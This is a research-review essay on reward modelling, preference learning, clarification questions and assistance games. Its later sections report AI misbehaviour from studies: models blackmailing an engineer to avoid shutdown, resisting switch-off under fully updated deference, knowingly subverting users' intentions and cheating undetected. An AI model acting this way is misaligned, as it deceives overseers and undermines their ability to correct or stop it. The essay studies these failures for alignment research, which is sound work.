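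To test this explanation, the researchers corrected for style by adding a weighted sum of the differences in length, lists, headings and bold type to each difference in reward. They fitted the weights to each test set. The correction made a large difference for GPT-4's labels and for votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels. But more votes brought no improvement, and the correction changed hardly anything on a set labelled by trained annotators. Style therefore explains only part of the flat trend, and Wang and colleagues leave the rest open.

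Another of their experiments suggests that the answer depends on how the replies are judged. They used the reward models to pick the best of 256 replies from a fixed assistant, then graded the choices with two AI-based tests. On Arena Hard, which explicitly calls for concise answers, grades kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the AI only judges which reply people would prefer, the 72-billion-parameter model's grades were best after 0.6 million pairs.

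If the explanation is a difference in taste, the models lacked the right kind of data. Fifteen million votes show precisely what Stack Exchange users like, which is not quite what other people like. Similarly, a million ten-minute code reviews would show what programmers think after ten minutes. The tastes of Stack Exchange users and other people do overlap. In a smaller trial, a model trained only on votes from the mathematics board predicted 62.9% of Chatbot Arena choices, about the same share as a model trained on votes from all of Stack Exchange.

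### How predictable are people's choices?

A figure like 62.9% is hard to judge without knowing the best possible score. If people disagree about a pair, no model can predict every individual's choice. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people who labelled replies for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The ceiling this implies depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two people agree 73% of the time. A perfect model would also predict 73% of choices, because it could only guess on the split pairs. If people instead split 84 to 16 on every pair, two people still agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73), but a perfect model would predict 84% of choices by always predicting the majority choice. Every other pattern with 73% agreement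 gives a ceiling between these two.

Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary language models, with no forum votes, on two public preference datasets. Their results come close to the pair of experiments described at the start of this section:

| Parameters | Training comparisons | Chatbot Arena choices predicted | Correct maths solutions picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | About 7,000 | 63.3% | 70.7% |
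| 72 billion | About 7,000 | 64.8% | 72.8% |
| 7 billion | About 800,000 | 66.2% | 76.6% |
| 72 billion | About 800,000 | 68.1% | 87.8% |

In mathematics, the larger model scores only 2 percentage points higher than the smaller one when comparisons are few, but 11 points higher when there are many, so computation and data seem to complement each other. On Chatbot Arena choices, making the model ten times larger adds less than 2 points, while using about a hundred times more comparisons adds about 3. If the site's visitors agree with each other about as often as OpenAI's labellers did, the best of these models is still 5 to 16 points below the ceiling.

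The larger dataset is a separate collection, so some of its advantage may come from its content rather than its size. The extra comparisons add surprisingly little. Most of the ability to predict these choices seems to come from pretraining or from the first few thousand comparisons.

### Changing the labels and nothing else

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took the labels for *WildReward* from ordinary chatbot conversations. When a user writes back that an answer is wrong, the complaint serves as a free label. A language model sorted such follow-up messages by how satisfied the user seemed, which gave 186,000 labelled replies. The researchers used these to train reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

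One experiment compared datasets of equal size, one of which came from ten times as many users as the other. The more varied data produced a better reward model at every size tested. Extra training cannot explain the difference, because the number of examples was the same.

Correcting a small share of the labels had a much larger effect. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a request, even if the refusal was justified. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and correct their labels, which changed about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on requests that a chatbot should refuse, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests.

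More conversations would not have had the same effect, because they would have contained more of the same complaints. The original labels were in a sense accurate, since those users did want an answer, but the researchers had decided that what a user wants should not count when a refusal is justified. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this kind of normative assumption. Here 572 labels were enough to teach the model this assumption, although it then applied it too widely.

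The right labels may also make up for a smaller model. On a set of pairs where length and formatting are misleading, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 68.6%, while two 70-billion-parameter models trained on conventional comparisons scored 47.8% and 54.0%. But the small model started from a newer language model, and both larger models beat it by about ten points on RewardBench, a widely used general test.

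### How far more comparisons go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much better an assistant's replies can get as the number of comparisons grows. Their theory treats the rewards of possible replies as random draws from a bell curve. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* replies, so returns diminish steeply even for a learner with unlimited computing power. The average gain over the base model is at most

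σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and *p* is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. *K* is the limit on how far the assistant may move from the base model, measured by the average of log(π/π₀), as in the section on finding good behaviour.

The formula takes the smaller of two terms, one for search and one for data. Picking the best of *N* sampled replies gives a *K* of about ln *N* − 1. If *p* is 1%, 300,000 comparisons make the data term about 8.7, which the search term reaches at about 16,000 samples. More comparisons do not raise the bound until *N* passes that number, after which more samples no longer raise it. In practice, too much search can also lower the true reward.

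Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each reward model, they found the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the best replies. For the smallest model, the predicted curve, based on √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

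A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people, so a neural network could certainly represent the target, and there was no disagreement between labellers. When the researchers added Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed a third of the labels, the trend was similar but the fit was slightly looser. They left a test with human preferences to future work, so the study shows what to expect if people's values are no harder to represent than another model's scores.

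### Does it help to think longer?

A standard reward model reads a reply and outputs a score. A reasoning reward model first writes out an analysis, which takes more computation per judgment. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently large benefit from reasoning. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, excluding texts with factual errors or serious grammatical mistakes. Standard reward models chose the text that human annotators preferred 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance, while a reasoning reward model did so 81.8% of the time. The paper suggests that modelling subjective preferences may require explicit reasoning.

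The two figures are not comparable, because the 52.7% is an average over four models and both languages, while the 81.8% is the best model's score in English. The three reasoning models average 64.6% across both languages, and the two other than the best model score between 50% and 63%. One of the standard models scores 62.6% in English, within a tenth of a point of the largest reasoning model.

Training data could explain much of the remaining gap. Four different groups built the seven reward models, and one of the standard models was designed for mathematics. The mathematics model's English scores match another standard model's in seven of the eight genres, which is probably a copying error. Two of the reasoning models have the same number of parameters, yet they score 56.8% and 81.8% in English. Both write out an analysis first, so something else must explain the 25-point difference, perhaps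 the language model each one started from.

Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose language models from 2025 as judges and found almost no correlation (0.08) between reasoning ability and accuracy. In English, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% at a high reasoning setting, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does no extended reasoning, scored 68.7%.

The labels have weaknesses too. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, which can fail to happen only if someone scores the texts equally. The scores also had to differ by at least one point on a four-point scale. The lengths of the preferred English texts vary about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so some pairs must differ considerably in length. The paper emphasizes swings between genres, such as one model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the models' scores in that genre are multiples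 of one eleventh, which suggests that it had only 11 pairs and that the model got two of them right.

If a model can match the English annotators' choices 82% of the time, those choices must be fairly predictable. So disagreement between annotators cannot explain why most of the other models scored so much lower.

The case for longer thinking is stronger when a judgment involves checking something. In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab (2026) asked models how far into a mathematical solution the first error occurs. They scored the answers by concordance, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the truth and 0 for none. A small network with 250 million parameters, trained on a limited number of examples, scored 0.01 because it gave nearly the same answer every time. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.69 with detailed instructions. But GPT-5 is also far larger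 and has learned far more, so reasoning may account for only part of the difference.

Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Think Twice* that how a model uses its thinking time also matters. They found that an earlier reasoning model spread its analysis thinly over many criteria. Their own model first picks a few criteria from a list of nine, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. It then rereads the two replies it is comparing with those problems in mind. They report the best overall results at the time on three tests of reward models. The models they compare were not all trained on the same data, so this result does not isolate the effect of thinking time either.

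These results fit the earlier point about labels that take a lot of computation to work out. A model can find out whether a proof is correct by calculating for longer, because the answer depends only on the proof. It can't work out which of two poems a particular annotator prefers in this way unless it has already learned the annotator's taste.

### Which results survive the confounds?

The most reliable results come from experiments that changed one thing at a time. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels but kept the model and the amount of training the same, so the corrections must have caused the difference in results. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same votes, so the larger models' advantage on questions with correct answers must have come from the models, whether through computation or prior knowledge.

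The evidence does not support the claim that subjective judgment needs explicit reasoning. The flat trend on subjective tests still holds, but it has several possible explanations and does not show that models cannot learn tastes.

None of these experiments shows a statistical-computational gap in human preferences. When one model fails, another may still succeed on the same data. For example, two reasoning models of the same size differed by 25 points.

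### Do models already know what people value?

If pretraining supplies most of what a reward model needs, language models may already have learned what people value. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that this should change some researchers' minds about how hard alignment is. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had long warned that it would be hard to write a function that scores outcomes as people would. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills or injures her.

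GPT-4 would be unlikely to make that mistake. Barnett points out that it usually does what people intend, and that its answers to moral questions are about as reasonable as an average person's. Developers can also read those answers. A later model of this kind could therefore serve as an adequate "human value function" for another system to try to maximise. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

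The usual reply is that MIRI never doubted that an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part is getting the AI to adopt them. Barnett agrees that MIRI always considered this hard, but cites talks and papers in which its researchers also treated specifying the values as a serious problem. In 2016, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

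The two sides also apply different standards. Barnett asks whether a model can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, a standard he thinks MIRI's own essays imply. A value function that meets this standard may still be unsafe to maximise, because strong optimisation leads to outcomes that the function wrongly rates highly (the worry about fragile value). It may also capture what people say today but not what they would conclude after long reflection.

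A system might know human values without adopting them. Training on predictions corrects false beliefs about people because they lead to wrong predictions, but an unwanted goal need not cause any, and may therefore go uncorrected. Developers can respond by rewarding good behaviour directly, so that unwanted goals reduce the reward too. But a system that behaves well only as a way to reach some other goal would earn the same rewards as one that has good behaviour as its goal.

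This is the same ambiguity between planner and reward, but now about the system instead of the person. The best evidence so far about which of the two systems training tends to produce comes from tests of whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Anthropic's earlier Claude models sometimes failed tests that offered them an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this out of Claude Sonnet 4, which gave in to the temptation in 22% of test runs:

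| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is surprising because in those conversations the user has to make the decision and Claude only gives advice. Training on them also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test can give a misleading impression of how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations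 far from its training.

So the quality of the data mattered much more than the quantity. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because the better examples teach the reasons for an action. Someone might refuse a bribe out of honesty, fear of being caught, or obedience to a rule, and an explanation narrows down which. The advice data also benefited from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

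The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations and cannot rule out serious misbehaviour elsewhere.

By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results with a similar method, which adds documents about AI behaviour before the final stages of training. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so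 it is unclear why their results differ.

One measurement by Kutasov and colleagues helps distinguish knowing values from adopting them. They trained a model on documents about the constitution, then asked it some questions in two ways, about what Claude thinks and about what "you" think. The answers differed, which they interpret as a sign that the model had not fully identified with the character it had learned about. The difference persisted when they added training examples with high-quality answers, and they also found it in Claude Opus 4.5.

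## What should alignment work do in each case?

A developer whose assistant doesn't do what people want can buy more labels or computing time, or reword the questions. None of these helps much if the evidence cannot determine what people want, or if the assistant correctly predicts what they want but does something else.

### Choosing which questions to ask

When data are scarce, asking better questions is often the easiest improvement. Suppose a traveller will pay up to some limit, between €0 and €1,024 extra, to take the train instead of flying. An assistant can ask whether they would pay €512 extra, then ask about €256 or €768 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range this way. Ten questions narrow the limit to a range of one euro. With prices chosen at random, the same precision takes about 2,000 questions, because most of the prices are far from the limit. If the traveller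 answers wrongly 10% of the time, an assistant that asks each of the ten questions nine times and takes the majority answer still finds the right range with 99% probability.

Active query selection means choosing each question based on earlier answers. When a preference depends on several features, a common method represents the remaining uncertainty about their weights as a region and picks the comparisons that shrink its volume most. If *x* is the difference in features between two options, comparing them adds the matrix xxᵀ to a running total, V, and the region's volume is proportional to 1/√(det V).

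Suppose the value of a rota depends on night shifts and days off, and V starts as the identity matrix. Ten comparisons between rotas that differ only by one night shift raise det V from 1 to 11. If five of the ten are instead between rotas that differ only by one day off, det V rises to 36 and the region is 1.8 times smaller.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build this rule into an algorithm that learns from comparisons of whole attempts at a task:

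1. The algorithm collects pairs of attempts without asking about them, until labelling them all would raise det V by a set factor.
2. It picks the pair that raises det V most, then the next, and stops once det V is as high as labelling every pair once would have made it.
3. A person compares the chosen pairs in one batch.
4. The algorithm refits the reward, shifts it at random to encourage exploration (as Wu and Sun's does), trains on the result and starts again.

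In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, this version scored higher than two simpler ones and needed far fewer comparisons. The task's built-in reward function made the comparisons, so no people were involved. If the total loss is to grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the number of comparisons still has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that depends on the problem and can be stronger for easy ones. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm also has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, so it saves people's time but needs more computation.

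For language models, the evidence on active selection is mixed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used 30 models to answer each prompt, then requested a comparison of two answers that could plausibly differ a lot in quality. Assistants trained on these comparisons matched or beat those trained on conventionally chosen pairs, with as little as a sixth of the labels.

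*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selection, although it took 20 times as long per round. Its method also favoured pairs with a large predicted gap, but both answers in each pair came from the model being trained. The results may differ because of the pool of answers, since selection matters more when the answers vary more. Selection did prevent occasional collapses in one small model.

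Language models supplied the labels in both studies. With human annotators, a comparison may be hard to predict only because they disagree about it. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that such disagreement makes crowd-sourced labels difficult for its methods, which assume a single annotator. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of both annotator and comparison as part of the design.

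A learner also needs fewer labels from one person if it has already learned from others. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model to infer which standard applies from a few example comparisons supplied alongside the replies it judges. More examples raised its accuracy on a general test from 60.5% to 70.8% without retraining. The model also outputs a confidence estimate, which a system could use to decide when to ask the person.

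### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose someone tells an assistant to book a table for Friday, and the assistant assigns a 70% probability to this Friday and 30% to the next. A correct booking is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question reduces the value by 1 because it takes the person's time and irritates them. Booking immediately is worth 7 on average and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure, it should book immediately, because that would be worth 9.5.

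The answer changes again if the person can easily correct a mistake. If a wrong booking that has to be fixed is worth 2 less than a right one, booking immediately is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 even at 70% confidence, which is more than asking is worth.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) automates this calculation. A language model proposes several things the person might mean, simulates the person's answers to a possible question, and estimates how much those answers would improve the assistant's performance. On household planning tasks with simulated users, the method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which asked about five times as many.

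Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested ordinary reasoning models, which generally asked fewer clarifying questions the more reasoning effort they used. If a developer mistakes missing information for a shortage of computation and increases the reasoning effort, the assistant could guess more often.

Better questions can reduce the computation needed. In a human study, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that training an assistant to ask clarifying questions brought its results closer to what users intended. The trained assistant used about 1,550 fewer tokens per round on internal reasoning and about 130 more on visible messages.

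### Systems that are unsure of their objective

An assistance game is a model in which a person and an AI system share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system therefore has a reason to watch the person, ask them questions and sometimes let them overrule it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) analyse the last of these in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a household robot is about to throw out an old box. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the box is rubbish and a 40% chance that it holds keepsakes. Throwing out rubbish is worth 10, throwing out keepsakes is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting immediately is therefore worth 2 on average. If the robot instead announces its plan and the person stops it only when the box holds keepsakes, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains by leaving the person in control, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues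 prove that this holds whenever the person chooses rationally and the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad.

The robot's incentive to let the person decide shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% confidence that the box is rubbish, announcing the plan is worth 9.9 and acting immediately is worth 9.8. If the person also makes the wrong call 5% of the time, announcing is worth only 9.4, so the robot does better by not giving them the choice. Sometimes this is right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

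The main objection to relying on a system's uncertainty about human values for safety is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once the system has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. A capable system may foresee this and prefer to stay on and finish learning rather than let people switch it off.

Defenders reply that if the system has learned the right values, its confidence is justified and little is lost. But that depends on the right values being among its hypotheses and its model of human error being correct. A system with the wrong error model could watch the person with the alarm for ten years, become certain that they want to sleep, and treat every protest as another mistake.

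*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of a wrong hypothesis (CIRL is an older name for assistance games). An action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a fact that only the person knows. A safe alternative is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error in its reward function and counts the −50 as 54. A system with the error rates the action above the alternative in both cases, so no instruction stops it. The action therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the system can gain in the other cases.

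Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the faulty system decides whether to obey. If designers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe alternative and shut down any system that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. The loss returns if the system can avoid situations where the shutdown button works. Carey's example supports adding a safeguard that still works when the model of values is wrong.

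Deference can also depend on what each side can observe. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less.

People can help by acting in ways that make their goals clear. Suppose that anyone making tea fills the kettle first, while someone making pasta is equally likely to start with the kettle or the saucepan. If tea and pasta are equally likely initially, seeing the person start with the kettle raises the probability of tea only to two-thirds, even if the person never errs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that this kind of limit exists and studies a remedy in which the person chooses actions that reveal the goal, and the assistant expects them to. A person making pasta then starts with the saucepan, so the assistant can infer from the kettle that the person is making tea.

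### Changing how people answer

Even plentiful labels can mislead a learner that has the wrong model of how people produce them. The obvious remedy is to improve the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to influence people to give answers that fit the model, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle that lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for a coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. One route might pick up a coin but end no nearer the goal, while another heads straight for the goal but stops short of it. Under the partial-return model, people compare the points scored on each route, which favours the one with the coin. Under the regret model, they compare how far each route departs from the best possible play, which favours the one that moves towards the goal.

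| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did answers fit the intended model better? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's points or regret | 39–43 | Yes, for both models |
| Taught people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Yes, for both models |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes for points, no for regret |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly, with a significant effect only for points |

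The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage the partial-return model, and which one "reflects better decision-making" to encourage the regret model. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage a third model significantly shifted answers towards the regret model instead.

Answers that fit the preference model better did not always produce a better reward function. People who learned to count points gave answers that matched the partial-return model more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers led to worse behaviour than the rewards learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to identifiability problems with that model.

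Such methods may change the values they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intended to change only how people express their values. They could check the learned rewards because they had taught participants the true reward function, but nobody has a known reward function for a person's real values. If a researcher asks the person with the alarm which morning reflects better decision-making, they will probably choose the one when they got up. The question's wording then serves as an error model, because it leads the researcher to treat staying in bed as a mistake without any argument that it is one.

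The usual question also influences people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research that treats preference labels as survey answers, which depend on the wording, rather than as measurements of a fixed quantity. They suggest collecting answers to different questions. For example, a person can judge that winning a lottery is better than losing it and that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A learner can use both judgments if each is labeled with the question that produced it.

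### Is the problem merely computational?

When computation is the limit, a developer can often change the problem to make it easier. Inferring someone's goals is tractable if they have few goals and each can take few forms, so an assistant that offers a short menu of tasks may avoid a search that an open-ended assistant would need. Collecting more data than the statistical minimum also helps in some cases. For example, repeated answers to the same comparisons can remove enough errors for linear programming to work.

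Assistance games proved easier than they looked. Planning under uncertainty about the objective is intractable in general, and earlier experiments had used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft game in which an assistant helps a player construct a house without seeing the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

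PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong. Even a carefully tuned version built only 7% of the house. A developer might have concluded that the player's actions revealed too little about the plan, and paid to record more players.

That diagnosis would have been wrong, because with the same simulated player and collection of houses, the AssistanceZero algorithm built 27% of the house and reduced the player's actions from about 200 to 158. It learns to predict the plan and the player's next move, and uses those predictions to choose its own actions. It predicts the type of block at each position separately, so it never has to list the possible plans. Human participants rated the assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and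 4.0 for an expert human.

Much of the extra computation was useful only during training. The assistant performed no worse when the algorithm's search was removed during use. More computation during use is a better remedy when the answer follows from information the model already has, as in checking a proof.

Faster computers can reasonably be expected to solve a computational problem if the running time is polynomial, but not if it is exponential. If a method takes *n*³ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem ten times as large. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same computer raises the largest feasible problem from, say, 40 variables to 50, and a computer a million times faster raises it to 60.

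Better algorithms can achieve more than better hardware, as Gaussian elimination does for learning parities without noise. But if LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe, no fast algorithm exists for the worst cases of learning from Massart noise, however intelligent the AI looking for one. A stronger AI might instead discover that real preferences have structure that makes them easy to learn. It might also refute the assumption that LWE is hard, as OpenAI did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

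### Should developers wait for stronger AI?

Some of the work of inferring values will become easier without special effort. Models with more information about people start with better priors, so they need fewer labels. Polynomial calculations will get faster, and AI systems can help find better algorithms, as GPT-6 Astra did for Kosoy and Pathak. A developer may also need only an account of human values that is good enough for the next generation of systems, which could then help improve it. On this view, solving the whole problem now would mean doing work by hand that better tools will soon do more easily.

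But the abilities that help a model infer human values also help it find errors to exploit in a learned reward. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* warns that this problem gets worse as models produce code and analysis too complex or time-consuming for people to judge accurately. Oh and colleagues saw a small-scale version when they trained models against a weak automatic judge. According to that judge, the trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons with their earlier versions, but their accuracy on general benchmarks sometimes fell by more than ten percentage points.

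Whether stronger models help or hurt overall depends on which ability grows faster. In Huang and colleagues' bound on the loss from an imperfect reward model, halving the model's typical error offsets a fourfold rise in the coverage coefficient. If the error halves but the coefficient rises tenfold, the bound increases by 58%.

Waiting also relies on the stronger system honestly reporting what it infers. Developers have to train that system on some objective before it can help, and if the objective is wrong, the system may benefit from misrepresenting human values. A stronger system also won't remove an ambiguity that remains with unlimited data and computation.

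Waiting for a more capable system is most justified where people can check its answer, for example by testing a proposed reward function on new comparisons, and least justified for assumptions about which human choices are mistakes. Developers can also let a system infer human values without giving it the power to act on the result, but they need a way to enforce that limit before the more capable system arrives.

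### Choosing assumptions and checking behaviour

When the evidence doesn't determine what people value, developers have to choose an assumption and defend it. They can start by checking which decisions depend on it. The two developers who disagree about the person with the alarm may still agree that the person wants to get up on the day of a job interview, so the alarm can keep ringing that day whichever developer is right.

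For ordinary mornings, the two sides have to argue about whether the evening decision should count. One could say it should, because the person makes it while awake and with time to think. The other could answer that the person isn't yet feeling the tiredness. If the assumption is stated, the person with the alarm can at least object to it.

A model that knows what people want and acts otherwise needs different work. AISI cites findings from METR, which evaluates AI models, that recent models knowingly subvert users' intentions on coding tasks. More labels explaining those intentions would do little for a model that already understands them. Developers have to change what training rewards or, as Kutasov and colleagues did, teach the model the reasons for good behaviour. They then have to test the model in situations unlike those in training.

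Testing can mislead if developers fix only the failures they catch. Suppose a model has learned 100 ways to cheat, 80 of them easy to detect and 20 hard. After several rounds of fixes, the 80 are gone and the model passes every test, but it can still cheat in the other 20 ways. AISI asks whether this process also leads models to develop more complex ways of cheating.

AISI suggests measuring how well auditors find such flaws through a contest in which one team builds a reward model with a hidden defect and another team tries to find it. If skilled auditors often miss planted defects, a clean audit of a real reward model is weak evidence that the model is sound.
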